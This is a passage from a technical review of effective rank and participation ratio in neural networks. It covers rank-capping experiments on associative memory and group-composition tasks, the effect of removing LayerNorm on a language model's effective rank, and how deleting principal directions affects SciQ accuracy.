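| Variance and covariance terms | Higher | Prevents useless outputs | Information kept |
| Rank term with a weight penalty | Higher | Better on later tasks | Size of weights |

A hard limit on rank is a more direct test. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) studied networks that store pairs of items in a single matrix and then retrieve one item from the other. Without a limit, effective rank rose with the number of pairs, from 2.4 for one pair to 15.1 for sixteen. The study then capped the rank throughout training. With four pairs in an 8-by-8 matrix, at most 0.04% of retrievals succeeded under a cap of 3 or less, compared with 97% under a cap of 4. With twelve pairs in a larger matrix, the success rate rose more gradually as the cap increased.

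*The Rank the Task Demands* (2026) ran a similar test on networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the permutations of a set of objects. The networks failed when their rank was capped one below the minimum for the task, and in the main test cases they succeeded when it was capped exactly at the minimum. The failure was unavoidable, since no matrix of lower rank could have met the threshold for success, so the more informative result is that training can find a solution with no spare rank.

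Both results fit the theory that a task sets a minimum rank. They concern the rank of a stored or output matrix, not the PR of a layer's activations. A cap below the minimum also removes information that the task needs, and neither result gives clear evidence that rank above the minimum does harm.

Changing a language model's architecture can alter its ER considerably, even when it predicts text equally well. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) replaced the usual normalisation with a function that bounds each activation. After 5,000 steps, the modified models had lower ER and predicted text less well than the ordinary ones. ER normally grows over this period, so the lower value might only have meant that the modified models had made less progress. But the ordinary models still had about 50% higher ER when they were stopped early, at the point where they predicted text as badly as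 the modified ones.

Li and colleagues changed the spectrum of trained models by deleting principal directions from their activations. In six models, removing the ten largest directions changed SciQ accuracy by at most about one percentage point. Keeping only those ten reduced accuracy to between 16% and 23%, near or below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Keeping the fifty largest gave only 31% to 33%.

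The measurements don't include PR before and after the deletions, but a typical spectrum shows how much it could change. With 2,048 eigenvalues proportional to 1/k, PR is 41, and deleting the ten largest raises it to about 290. If the models' spectra were similar, their activations became about seven times as diffuse with almost no effect on their answers. Keeping only the ten largest lowers PR to 5.5, but this also deletes the many small directions that the answers depend on.
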